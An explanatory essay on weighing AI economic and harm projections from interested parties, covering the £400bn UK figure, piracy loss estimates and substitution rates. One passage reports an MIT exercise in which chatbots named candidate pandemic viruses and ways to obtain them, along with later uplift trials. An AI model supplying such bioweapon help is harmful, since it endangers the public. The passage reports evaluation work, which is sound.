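# Weighing AI harm and benefit projections commissioned by interested parties

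## What a commissioned projection is and how it is put together

A commissioned projection is an estimate of a future effect that an interested party paid for or produced itself. AI projections of this kind cover economic growth, jobs, artists' incomes and disasters, and they can differ widely even for the same country and year. In 2023 the consultancy Public First estimated, in a study for Google, that AI could add more than £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. The British government's later central estimate is £120 billion. Both figures appear in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer in which the minister Kanishka Narayan attributed the first to the Google study and called the government's own estimates "hugely uncertain".

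The two figures measure nearly the same thing. The government's is in gross value added (GVA), the value of what an economy produces minus the inputs it uses up, which is close to GDP. Public First used the looser term "economic value", but it equated the £400 billion with growth of 2.6 percent a year. *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025), written for the same consultancy, restated the figure as "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth". So both appear to be amounts per year. The government's figure ranges from £55 billion to £140 billion, and even the top of that range is about a third of Google's figure.

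The single number that people quote in public is the headline figure. Its size depends mostly on assumptions that rarely travel with it.

### Who pays for projections, and what they stand to gain

An interested party is any person or body that gains money, members, influence or a policy if people believe a projection. AI companies are the clearest example. Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) puts the £400 billion estimate in the same executive summary as Google's requests to government for a National Skills Service, a higher target for public research spending, a publicly supported research cloud, and "Innovation Impact Assessments" to stop regulation from becoming a barrier to growth. Public First said that Google had supplied no extra data and did not endorse the estimates, though Google's UK head repeated the £400 billion in her foreword. Public First's *Google's Economic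 Impact in the UK* (2026) again pairs large totals with requests on training, infrastructure and "pro-innovation" regulation. Google's competitor Microsoft also commissioned a Public First study, which it announced in *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*. Consultancies that publish such numbers under their own names have a similar stake, because they sell advice to firms that are adopting AI.

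Rights holders gain from projections of large losses. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, commissioned the firm PMP Strategy to estimate how generative AI will affect creators' incomes. PMP projected that 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenue would be "at risk" in 2028, together about €8.5 billion a year. CISAC wrote that it had ordered the study to show how much value copyright works bring to AI companies, and it called on lawmakers to require transparency and payment.

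Unions and their political allies gain members and win labor legislation if people expect mass job losses. In the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders projected that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They asked ChatGPT to read the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. Their proposals include a robot tax, a 32-hour week and more than doubling union membership. Two years earlier, Google's consultants, Public First, had asked a language model much the same question about 17,000 work tasks in a US occupational database, and used the answers to estimate added value in pounds.

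Safety groups and the foundations that fund them mainly estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A high estimate helps a group raise money, recruit and get its case for regulation heard, and it supports the funder's choice of cause. People in the industry also make alarming projections. The Senate staff quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Such a warning may be sincere, but it also gives investors reason to expect a very capable product.

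A government that has promised growth also has a stake in these numbers, even if it looks like a neutral user of them. In the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she wanted to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large rich economies, and the introduction repeats the £55–140 billion range. That range is based on a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in productivity growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent budget forecaster, was more guarded. It expected a lift of at most 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

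### The chain of multiplication

Most of these projections, whatever their subject and whoever paid, share one structure:

headline figure = quantity affected × share that changes × value per unit × multiplier

The quantity might be a country's workers, its yearly output or the number of songs people stream. The share has different names in different debates. For piracy it is the substitution rate, the share of pirated copies that each replace a sale, and the term is also used for AI works that displace human ones. For jobs and growth the share usually has two components. Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The adoption rate is the share of firms or tasks in which people do use it at a given date. For a disaster the share is a probability. The value per unit is a price, a wage or a percentage gain in output. The multiplier,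 which some authors leave out, scales up the direct effect to include knock-on effects, such as those on suppliers and those from workers spending their wages.

Besides the numbers to be multiplied, the author chooses a date and a baseline. The baseline is the world without the thing under study, against which the author counts the gain or loss. PMP's baseline for creators was a 2028 without generative AI. In work on dangerous uses of AI, the baseline determines whether a projection measures total harm or marginal risk, which is the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

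In an invented example, a country has 10 million office workers, AI changes the work of 20 percent of them by 2030, and each of those workers produces £2,000 more a year. If the author applies a multiplier of 1.5, the projected benefit is £6 billion a year. A second author who uses the same multiplier but counts everyone who does some desk work, and expects faster adoption and a larger gain per worker, would project a larger benefit.

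| Part of the chain | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity affected | 10 million workers | 20 million workers |
| Share that changes | 20% | 40% |
| Value per unit, per year | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Multiplier | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Headline figure | £6 billion | £48 billion |

The second author has doubled three inputs, which makes the headline figure eight times as large. None of the three changes looks outrageous, and each might be defensible on its own. Halving the same inputs instead would give £0.75 billion, so the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 64. A sensitivity test, which changes one assumption at a time to see how far the headline figure moves, can therefore be falsely reassuring. Here, doubling one input at a time would raise the first author's £6 billion to only £12 billion.

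The baseline can change the result as much as any of the inputs. If ordinary software would have given the same workers an extra £1,000 each by 2030 anyway, AI accounts for only half of the gain, and £6 billion becomes £3 billion. The formula gives a gross effect, which counts only gains or only losses. A net effect requires a second calculation for the other side. Part of the gross sum may also be a transfer, which is money that moves from one seller to another without leaving the economy. The business news site Bdaily warned in *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) that the £400 billion estimate took no account of the impact on some jobs and businesses, so it appears to be a gross figure.

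The chain of steps behind a real projection can be very short. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer about a training program, multiplies 10 million workers by average output of about £77,000 each and by a gain of 1 percent to get "over £7.5 billion" a year. The 10 million is the program's target for 2030, the £77,000 is a statistic, and the 1 percent is an assumption that officials called cautious. If the gain were 2 percent, the projected benefit would double.

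The same explainer contains the longer chain behind the £120 billion. It starts from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 paper from the OECD, the research and policy body of the richer countries. The OECD's measure is labor productivity, or output per unit of labor. (Other economists prefer total factor productivity, output per combined unit of labor and capital, and the two kinds of percentage are not interchangeable.) The officials then proceeded as follows for the middle of three adoption paths:

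1. Adoption grows by a constant proportion each year, from 5 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2034. That puts it at 19.2 percent in 2030.
2. Since 19.2 is 40.8 percent of 47, they took 40.8 percent of the ten-year benefit to have arrived by 2030.
3. A productivity gain of 0.97 percent a year compounds to 10.1 percent over the ten years.
4. Multiplying 10.1 percent by 40.8 percent gives a gain of 4.1 percent in 2030.
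5. Forecast GVA for 2030 is £2,840 billion, and 4.1 percent of that is £117 billion.

The £120 billion in the minister's answer is presumably this £117 billion, rounded. In the general chain, the quantity is GVA, the share is 40.8 percent, the value per unit is 10.1 percent, and there is no multiplier. The same steps give about £55 billion for the slow path, which ends at 30 percent adoption, and £140 billion for the rapid path, which ends at 60 percent. The arithmetic behind the published range is therefore correct, but that doesn't show whether adoption will follow any of the three curves.

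Public First used a language model to estimate, for each of the 17,000 tasks, how likely AI was to cut the time taken by at least half. The consultants weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, added the results up by employment and wages, and converted them from American to British occupations. They then assumed that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years. The published list of steps omits the share of that effect they expected by 2030, which was only seven years away. A reader therefore can't reproduce Google's figure from the published steps, although a calculator is enough to reproduce the government's.

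### Forecast, scenario and potential

A projected figure can be a forecast, a scenario or an estimate of "potential". A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will. An estimate of potential is usually an upper limit, based on people using a technology everywhere it could work.

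*Agents, robots, and us*, from the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, separates technical potential from scenarios more clearly than most projections do. The institute estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities accounting for 57 percent of American working hours. It described this as technical potential and "not a forecast of job losses", and it included technologies that engineers had demonstrated only in a laboratory. It also warned that adoption could take decades, as it did for electricity. Its dollar figure, about $2.9 trillion a year for the United States by 2030, is a scenario based on the middle of the institute's adoption paths, and it depends on firms redesigning their work around the machines.

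People who quote a projection often drop these distinctions. Directly after Amodei's warning about unemployment, the Senate staff quoted an earlier McKinsey estimate that AI had the potential to automate 60 to 70 percent of employees' time, so the estimate reads as a prediction about jobs. Similarly, the text of the staff's own report describes its 100 million figure as "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively, but the subtitle has only "could destroy".

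Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) likewise states only that AI "could" create over £400 billion "under the right conditions". A gain of £50 billion in 2030 would not disprove this, because someone could always say that the conditions were not right. In the government's "central" estimate, "central" refers to the middle of three adoption paths, and the officials gave no probability for any of them.

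### Piracy losses as the nearest precedent

Estimates of what copyright piracy and counterfeiting cost are decades older than AI projections and have the same weak point. Nobody can observe how many people would have paid for a film if they had been unable to copy it, so the estimator has to assume a substitution rate. Time will only partly solve this problem for AI projections. By 2031 statisticians will know how large the British economy was in 2030, but not how large it would have been without AI, and the £120 billion is the difference between the two.

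The politics were also similar. The industries that wanted stronger protection held much of the information about sales and losses, and their advocates quoted the totals while lawmakers considered stricter rules. The best-known American total, $250 billion a year, was usually attributed to the FBI. Princeton CITP's *Piracy Statistics and the Importance of Journalistic Skepticism* recounts that when people tried to trace the figure, even the FBI could not explain how it was calculated. CISAC's study also comes while legislatures are reviewing copyright law, as CISAC notes in presenting it.

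Piracy is a useful comparison because auditors later examined the estimates. A US intellectual property law of October 2008 directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to examine how people had quantified the losses. In GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2010), the auditors reported that they could not substantiate three widely cited government estimates because no underlying studies existed. They also found that the assumed substitution rate can have an enormous effect on the result, as with the eightfold difference in the invented example.

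### What an interest proves

A commissioned projection can be correct even if its sponsor had a motive to exaggerate, and the interested party often has the best data and the strongest reason to do the work. Researchers can test whether sponsors' results differ on average from other people's (the sponsor effect), but even a large average difference would not show whether a particular projection is wrong. A sponsor's interest does justify a closer look at the inputs, because the person choosing them had a reason to prefer some values and could do so without falsifying anything.

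Two British examples show that you can't reliably predict a projection's figure from who produced it. KPMG and Google both sell services to firms that adopt AI, but the figure in KPMG's *Productivity boost from Generative AI could add £31 billion of GDP* (2023) was about one-thirteenth of the one in Google's study, which came out a month later.

The second is BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity*. BCG estimated that AI would contribute 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, and noted that this was below the OECD's comparable scenarios, on which the government relies. The £1 trillion in the title is the top of BCG's range, and it is so large because it is the total gain over a decade.

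## How an estimate loses its source, and what audits found

To check a projection's inputs, a reader first has to find the projection. This is often hard because people copy a headline figure from one another and leave out who calculated it, from what data and with what reservations. Each official body that repeats the figure makes it look better supported without adding evidence. The best-documented case is the American piracy figures, which journalists and then federal auditors traced as far back as they could.

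### From a guess to 750,000 jobs

In 1986 Malcolm Baldrige, the US Secretary of Commerce, put the number of jobs lost to intellectual property infringement at 130,000 to 750,000, a range whose top is almost six times its bottom. The journalist Julian Sanchez investigated the estimate for the technology site Ars Technica in October 2008. In *Straight from the Source*, a follow-up post on his blog, Sanchez (2008) called it a "blind and preposterously broad guess".

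Two years later, the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that studies trade, asked companies about their losses, including lost jobs. Answering was voluntary, and companies with large losses presumably had the most reason to respond, so it is hard to extrapolate from their replies to the whole economy. Sanchez nevertheless took the highest total loss the study could support and calculated that it implied roughly 15,000 lost jobs. The number people were still quoting in 2008 was 50 times as large.

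A commenter on another blog then claimed to have written the ITC report, though Sanchez couldn't verify this. According to the commenter, the office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements, had demanded an estimate that the ITC did not have the data to make. The commenter said they supplied a range with as many qualifications as possible, and that officials at the press conference immediately began using the upper limit.

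A few years later the ITC's chairman wanted an updated figure for a speech. The commenter called the IACC, an anti-counterfeiting group, and asked what number it was using. The group gave one but warned that it had extrapolated it from the commenter's own earlier estimate of $61 billion. If the story is true, the government asked industry for a new figure and received an enlarged version of its own estimate.

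### The $250 billion

The larger figure became official in 2002, when an FBI press release put American businesses' losses to counterfeiting at $200 billion to $250 billion a year. The FBI couldn't tell Sanchez where the estimate came from, but he also followed up Congressman John Conyers's claim that it came from *Forbes*. Princeton CITP recounts that he found a short 1993 *Forbes* article that described counterfeit merchandise as "a $200 billion enterprise worldwide" without giving a source.

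The *Forbes* number is the size of the world market in fakes. If the FBI's figure derives from it, then somebody treated counterfeiters' worldwide sales as American companies' losses. Sanchez thought this had happened, though he couldn't prove it.

The two quantities have little to do with each other. If someone buys a fake watch for $20, counterfeiters' sales rise by $20. The watchmaker loses nothing if the buyer would never have paid for the real watch, but perhaps thousands of dollars if the buyer would have. The victims also live in more than one country.

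Advocates of stricter copyright law then quoted the figure as the cost of "counterfeiting and piracy", although the press release covered only counterfeiting. Stricter copyright law does little to stop the sale of fake handbags or car parts. The Institute for Policy Innovation, which also wanted stricter copyright law, put the cost of copyright infringement at $58 billion, less than a quarter of the figure the other advocates quoted.

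In the same year, US Customs and Border Protection issued a press release that attributed losses of $200 billion in revenue and 750,000 jobs to counterfeit merchandise. If the jobs number was Baldrige's, as seems likely, the press release omitted the lower end of his 1986 range and presented his guess about every kind of infringement as a statistic about counterfeit goods.

### What the auditors established

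For its 2010 audit, the GAO asked the agencies for the studies behind the three estimates it could not substantiate. The Register's *US gov cries foul on MPAA piracy claims* reproduces the GAO's account of their replies.

FBI officials told them that the bureau had no record of any data or method behind the $200–250 billion estimate, and that nobody could corroborate it. An official at the customs agency described its two numbers as discredited and of uncertain origin. The agency had circulated a memo in March 2009 telling staff not to use them, but another part of the Department of Homeland Security was still using them.

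The third estimate was that American makers of car parts lost $3 billion in sales to counterfeits. The industry's trade association credited it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the OECD repeated it, citing the association. FTC officials searched their reports and archives but found no record of the estimate, and they could not recall the commission ever developing or using it. Readers of the OECD's report would have had good reason to trust the figure, since an intergovernmental body had published it and it appeared to come from a regulator.

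The auditors also criticized estimates that were backed by a study. Public Knowledge's *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers* reports that government agencies had relied on industry studies even where the trade associations refused to disclose their data and methods. Many of the studies assumed that each buyer of a fake would otherwise have paid full price for the real product. That may be roughly right for counterfeit medicines, whose buyers usually think they are getting the real product. It is much less likely for films, because people who buy a pirated disc almost always know it is pirated.

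Public Knowledge is an advocacy group that campaigns against tougher copyright enforcement, so it is also an interested party. Its complaint about the order of events is fair, though, because Congress acted on the numbers before having them audited. The law that commissioned the audit also increased the penalties for infringement, and it cited studies of the same kind as part of its justification.

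The auditors went out of their way to recognize the damage piracy does to American companies and citizens, as The Register acknowledged in an article mocking the industry's numbers. Public Knowledge likewise called piracy and counterfeiting a significant problem and wrote that the auditors had pointed this out. The auditors also wanted estimators to consider offsetting effects, such as the money that buyers of cheap copies have left to spend on other things. But an estimate without a study behind it is no reason to think that the true loss is either small or $250 billion.

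The federal government has kept publishing the number. In June 2026, StopFakes, an official US website about intellectual property theft, still stated on the page *Are Counterfeiting and Piracy Serious Problems?* that American companies lose between $200 billion and $250 billion. The page cites customs seizures for all of fiscal year 2010, which ended several months after the audit came out, so somebody wrote or updated the page after the audit.

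The page also names more sources than before, crediting the FBI, Interpol, the World Customs Organization and the International Chamber of Commerce with an estimate that 7 to 8 percent of world trade is in counterfeit goods. It equates this with as much as $512 billion in lost sales worldwide, which again assumes that every fake replaces a genuine purchase. On these numbers, American companies would bear between 39 and 49 percent of the world's losses. The page doesn't explain why their share would be so large.

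### How the £400 billion became official

The British AI figure was better sourced at first. The study behind it exists, and Public First put Google's name in the title, stated in the text that Google had commissioned the work, and described the method at the end. Google has also been open about its role, attributing the £400 billion to "Google and Public First's" report in a later policy agenda for the UK. Government documents later left out Google's name.

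The figure entered official use in January 2025 through DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). DSIT was the government's science and technology department. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired a public research agency, and it made 50 recommendations. In October 2025 the figure appeared in the title of a press release from the government's skills agency, Skills England's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*. The agency's chair, Phil Smith, used it again on a UK government blog on 28 January 2026. The wording changed at almost every step:

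| Date | Where | Wording | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Public First | AI tools "could create over £400 billion in value" | Its own model, with Google named as sponsor |
| July 2023 | Google, announcing the study | As above, but "under the right conditions" | Public First |
| January 2025 | DSIT | AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion" | Public First, in a footnote |
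| October 2025 | Skills England, press release | AI adoption could boost the economy "by up to £400 billion" | The Action Plan |
| 28 January 2026 | UK government blog | "AI's potential to add £400 billion to the economy" | None |
| 26 October 2026 | UK Parliament, minister's answer | Generative AI tools "could create over £400 billion in value" | Public First, with Google named as sponsor |

The Action Plan wrote of growing the economy instead of creating "value", a change Public First had invited by restating the value as a growth rate. The change matters because an economy grows only by the net amount, while the £400 billion was apparently a gross figure. The word "additional" doesn't indicate that. The Action Plan also omitted Google's condition and the restriction to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. Its footnote gives the title, *Google's Impact in the UK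 2023*, from which a reader might guess who paid, but doesn't identify Google as the sponsor.

The plan's status was ambiguous. DSIT lists it as an independent report, and the views in it are Clifford's, but the Secretary of State presented it to Parliament with a foreword praising its ambition. Officials who quoted it afterward could reasonably believe they were quoting the government. By then a consultancy's estimate for Google had become an official figure, although there is no sign that anyone in government had tested it.

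Skills England replaced "over" with "up to", which turned a minimum into a maximum. Stanton, writing for Public First itself, had already used "up to" earlier in 2025. A gain of £5 billion would be consistent with "up to £400 billion" and contradict "over £400 billion". Most readers will still remember the same number from either version.

The skills agency's title went further and presented the £400 billion as the size of a "skills gap", as if training could deliver all of it. Stanton had written that only half of the gain depended on getting the workforce to use AI. His piece promoted a training study that Public First had carried out with Google.

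The press release credited the estimate to the Action Plan alone. The research it announced, Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), cites both the plan and the Google study, but journalists are more likely to read the release. The release also quotes Google's UK director of public policy, who welcomed the agency's work and described AI as "a productivity boost worth billions". It does not disclose that her company had paid for the estimate, which appears near the top of the release.

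Workplace Journal (2025), a trade publication, then presented the possible gain as a loss. It reported the release under a headline warning that businesses faced a "£400bn growth loss" without urgent training. Public First had estimated the same £400bn as a gain over an economy without the new tools, but the publication presented it as a shortfall from an economy that had already received the full benefit.

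### Two official figures on one day

Smith's blog post of 28 January 2026, which promoted a program of free online courses called AI Skills Boost, repeated the old figure without a source. The science department published its explainer for the program the same day. In it, UK government officials gave a much lower range of £55 billion to £140 billion, included a worked example, and called the range "highly uncertain".

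The new estimate soon lost some of its qualifications. The UK government press release for the program mentioned only the top of the range, "up to £140 billion in annual economic output", just as 750,000 was the top of Baldrige's range. The old number also stayed in use. *Supporting UK businesses and the workforce with AI adoption* (Smith, 2026), an article for a business supplement, repeated that AI could boost the economy by up to £400 billion.

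Doubts about the £400 billion figure predated the explainer. Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), which summarizes a *WIRED* investigation, reports that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked ministers about the figure's origin in January 2025, the month the plan appeared, and got no response. *WIRED* also found that ministers had had the lower estimate since at least November 2025, two months before Smith's post.

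The government gave a clear answer in October 2026, 21 months after the plan, when Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on AI, asked in Parliament what evidence supported the figure and whether the government would publish the analysis. Kanishka Narayan named the Google study and said the underlying analysis was already public. That is only partly true, since the published method omits one step. Stan (2026), in *UK now puts AI’s 2030 boost at £120bn, not the £400bn*, pointed out that Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure in the answer.

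By then Public First had more or less abandoned it as a forecast for 2030. Its head of economics, Jonathan Dupont, told *WIRED* that the 2023 model had assumed much faster adoption than the government's numbers do, and that a firm has to update its assumptions as it learns more. The consultancy hadn't changed its view of AI's overall potential, but its central estimate of what Britain would achieve by 2030 was now "much closer to the Government's number". It also maintained that all its research was independent and the judgments its own. Bot Mutiny notes that *WIRED* reported no finding of bias.

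The British figure came from a study that officials could have opened at any time, and they would have read on its first page that it was about Google. This differs from the FBI's figure, for which officials had no study to produce when the auditors asked. In London, probably nobody whose job involved promoting AI had much reason to look. The study was also three years old when Narayan answered, and a projection that depends on the speed of adoption can go out of date sooner than that, even if it was done carefully.

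### Citations on AI and bioterrorism

People who warn of harm from AI can lose track of their evidence in a similar way. In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, published an audit of this kind, *Propaganda or Science*, on the discussion site LessWrong. It examined *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. The paper argued that some future AI models might be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download, run and modify. One danger it discussed was that such a model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

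1a3orn checked the paper's citations on biological risk and concluded that none provided good evidence for its claim. The best were Anthropic's statements about its own tests, but outsiders could not see the data. The others, in 1a3orn's account, traced back to a single exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and described ways to obtain them.

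The exercise had no comparison group of students with only a search engine, so it could show that a chatbot will repeat dangerous information, but not that the chatbot gave anyone an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Several citations in a row look like several pieces of evidence, and a reader who doesn't open them can't tell that they all rely on the same weak evidence. 1a3orn also objected that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI catastrophe as a priority, had funded almost all of the papers that came out badly.

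GovAI could reasonably reply that its paper was about models more capable than those of 2023, and that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who accepts that argument may want restrictions before there is proof of harm, and needn't cite the MIT exercise to support that view. This supports the policy but doesn't answer the criticism of the citations. The audit's objection to the funding is weaker than its other criticisms, because a foundation that worries about a danger will naturally pay for research on it, and the missing comparison group would be a flaw whoever had paid.

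Later researchers ran the comparison that the students had not. In a January 2024 study by the research organization RAND, teams planned a biological attack using either a chatbot and the internet or the internet alone, and expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Anthropic ran its own trial in 2025 with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and reported that people with the model produced clearly better plans than people with only the internet. So 1a3orn could be right about the 2023 evidence while the danger was growing, much as the GAO could reject the FBI's number without denying that counterfeiters do damage.

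### Rules that came out of the piracy dispute

Britain had already tried to deal with this problem in copyright. In 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, commissioned Ian Hargreaves, a professor of journalism, to review the country's intellectual property laws. Hargreaves's report, *Digital Opportunity* (2011), called much of the evidence he was offered "lobbynomics". He attributed this to private companies holding most of the data on copyright. The data reach the public mainly in support of a lobbyist's argument, and seldom as findings that an independent researcher has verified. His first recommendation was that the government base policy on objective evidence as far as possible.

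The UK's Intellectual Property Office followed this with a short guide, *Good Evidence for Policy*, for people who send it evidence. Its three criteria are that evidence should be clear, verifiable and capable of being peer-reviewed. In practice, people have to explain their method and assumptions in terms others can follow, and provide enough of the data for others to check the result. The guide doesn't exclude research that an interested party has paid for. That seems right, since excluding it would have shut out many of the people who know the most about sales and losses.

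The FBI's figure would fail because there is nothing to verify. Anthropic's private test results from 2023 would also fail, even if they were accurate. The government's £120 billion estimate does well because anyone can repeat the calculation and dispute the adoption curve. Google's £400 billion estimate falls in between because every step is public except the one that determines how much of the benefit arrives by 2030.

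The guide covers intellectual property, and officials working on AI did not have to apply it. Sumedha Deshmukh of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, proposed something similar after Narayan's answer. Bot Mutiny reports that she told *WIRED* the government should test the numbers it receives before basing policy on them, pay for independent research, and measure whether the promised gains occur.

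## Substitution: how many copies or AI works replace a sale

In most projections of lost sales, the input that matters most is the substitution rate. The basic calculation is:

loss = copies × substitution rate × price

Suppose people download a million unauthorized copies of an album that sells for £10. If every download replaces a sale, the substitution rate is 1 and the label loses £10 million in sales. If one download in five replaces a sale, the rate is 0.2 and the loss is £2 million. If none of the downloaders would have bought the album, the rate is 0 and the label loses nothing.

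The rate can also fall below zero. Some people buy an album because they have heard a free copy, an effect known as sampling. If sampling brings in 50,000 more sales than the free copies displace, the rate is −0.05 and the label gains £500,000. The balance probably differs between media. Most people watch a film once, so a free copy leaves them no reason to buy it, whereas someone who likes a pirated song may later buy the album or a concert ticket.

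### Rates that industries assumed or asked for

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, published a yearly estimate with the market research firm IDC. IDC estimated how many programs people had installed, subtracted the number they had paid for, and multiplied the rest by retail prices. The alliance called the result the industry's losses. This assumes a substitution rate of 1, as many of the studies that the GAO criticized also did. But a student who installs a pirated copy of professional design software might otherwise have used a cheaper or free program.

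Later editions multiplied the number of unlicensed copies by their price and called the result the "commercial value" of unlicensed software. That term is accurate because it implies nothing about what anyone would have bought, but it also means the figure is no longer an estimate of loss.

The film studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association of America, commissioned a study from the consultancy L.E.K. in 2005. L.E.K. asked consumers what they would have bought if they couldn't have got pirated versions. Asking them is better than assuming that every pirated copy replaces a sale, but people are poor judges of what they would have done, and some may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. L.E.K. estimated the industry's total loss at $6.1 billion, according to Public Knowledge.

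The study's most embarrassing mistake was attributing 44 percent of the industry's domestic losses to college students, an error unrelated to the substitution rate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Revised MPAA piracy study puts less blame on students*, the MPAA used the study to press colleges to act against file sharing and to support a House bill that would have forced them to. In January 2008 the association withdrew the number and blamed "human error". The correct share was about 15 percent, or nearly $250 million a year, according to the MPAA statement that ecoustics reproduced. At 44 percent, the students' share would have been roughly $700 million.

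Even 15 percent overstated what colleges could do about the problem. Only about a fifth of students lived on campus, so campus networks may have accounted for around 3 percent of the losses. The MPAA found the mistake itself while updating the study and promised to have a third party check the new numbers. It did not change its policy, and Campus Technology's *MPAA Rescinds College Piracy Figures, Remains Unrepentant on Policy* (2008) notes that the MPAA still called student piracy a "profound" problem.

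### Rates that economists measured

Economists measuring the substitution rate from behavior have to account for popularity. A hit album sells well and also attracts many downloads, so a simple comparison of albums would make piracy appear to raise sales. Similarly, people who love music tend to both buy and copy a lot of it.

*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf, 2007) used German school holidays to separate the effect of downloading from the effect of an album's popularity. German teenagers shared more files when they were off school, which made albums easier for Americans to download but did not change how much Americans liked them. The effect of this extra downloading on American album sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz, disputed both the data and the method.

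Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel asked American college students which albums they had bought and which they had downloaded for *Piracy on the High C's* (2006). They used differences in access to fast internet connections to separate the effect of downloading from the effect of liking music. They found that downloads displaced some purchases, but their main estimate was far below one lost purchase per download.

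Brett Danaher and Michael Smith (2014) studied digital film sales after the American authorities closed Megaupload, a large file-hosting site. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, they report that sales rose more in countries where more people had used the site. The film industry helped fund their research center, but the comparison uses actual sales, and the result is hard to explain if piracy does no harm.

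The most ambitious European study had a public sponsor, the European Commission, which hired the Dutch consultancy Ecorys in January 2014, for €369,871, to estimate substitution rates for copyrighted works. That autumn Ecorys surveyed almost 30,000 people in six member states, according to CopyBuzz's *EC Diagnosed with © 'Ostrich Syndrome'*. *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2014), the resulting report, covers music, films and series, books, and games, and uses the same method in every country.

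In general, van der Ende and colleagues found no robust statistical evidence that online piracy displaced sales. The exception was recent hit films, for which every ten illegal views displaced four legal ones. For games, the estimate suggested that piracy increased legal purchases, as it would if people tried games illegally before buying them.

When the study became public, the headline of The Next Web's *EU paid for a report that concluded piracy isn't harmful* (2017) overstated the result, though the article quotes the report's warning that its finding "does not necessarily mean that piracy has no effect". A survey can miss a real effect if people's habits vary a lot and their memories are poor. Treating such a result as proof of a zero substitution rate is as unjustified as the software industry's rate of 1.

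Ecorys delivered the report in May 2015, but the Commission did not publish it. It became public in September 2017, after Julia Reda, the European Parliament's only Pirate Party member, obtained it through a freedom of information request. In the meantime, the Commission had proposed a new copyright directive. Public bodies can evidently withhold inconvenient evidence too, although Reda was also an interested party.

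None of these measurements supports a rate of 1, and the results for films make a rate of 0 implausible as a general rule. The rate also varies so much between media that a single number for all of them would be misleading.

### How PMP Strategy arrived at 24 percent

The study that CISAC, the authors' societies' confederation, commissioned on generative AI has no count of AI works to put into the piracy formula. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) instead starts from creators' income and estimates how much of it AI will take away:

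loss = creators' revenue in 2028 without generative AI × share lost to AI

PMP calls this share the cannibalization rate. It combines how much of the market AI works will take with how much of that would otherwise have gone to people, so it is not quite a substitution rate in the piracy sense. A 20 percent loss could mean that AI works take 20 percent of the market and replace human works one for one. It could also mean that AI works earn twice what creators lose, because only half of their revenue would otherwise have gone to people.

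For music, PMP started with the €11.8 billion in royalties that CISAC's member societies collected in 2023. It divided the royalties by source, forecast each part to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist, and then applied a rate to each part.

| Source of music royalties | 2023 | 2028 without AI | Share lost | Loss in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | €4.5bn | €6.9bn | 30% | €2bn |
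| TV and radio | €3.4bn | €3.5bn | 22% | €0.7bn |
| Live and background | €3.1bn | €4.2bn | 21% | €0.8bn |
| CD and video | €0.4bn | €0.4bn | 21% | €0.1bn |
| Other | €0.3bn | €0.7bn | Little or none | Little or none |
| Total | €11.8bn | €15.8bn | 24% | €3.8bn |

Within these segments, PMP left out income it thought AI was unlikely to affect. For example, it assumed that concert audiences will still want to see a musician.

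Only the 2023 column contains measurements. The 2028 column is a forecast based on past growth and market trends. The rates are judgments, and PMP says it based them on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. Of the 54 entries in the interview list, 24 are for collecting societies. Google, Microsoft and the streaming service Deezer also took part, so PMP did not hear only from rights holders. But it says it built and validated the assumptions with the societies and CISAC's own team. The sponsor and its members therefore helped choose the inputs that determine the result, although PMP describes its view as independent and objective.

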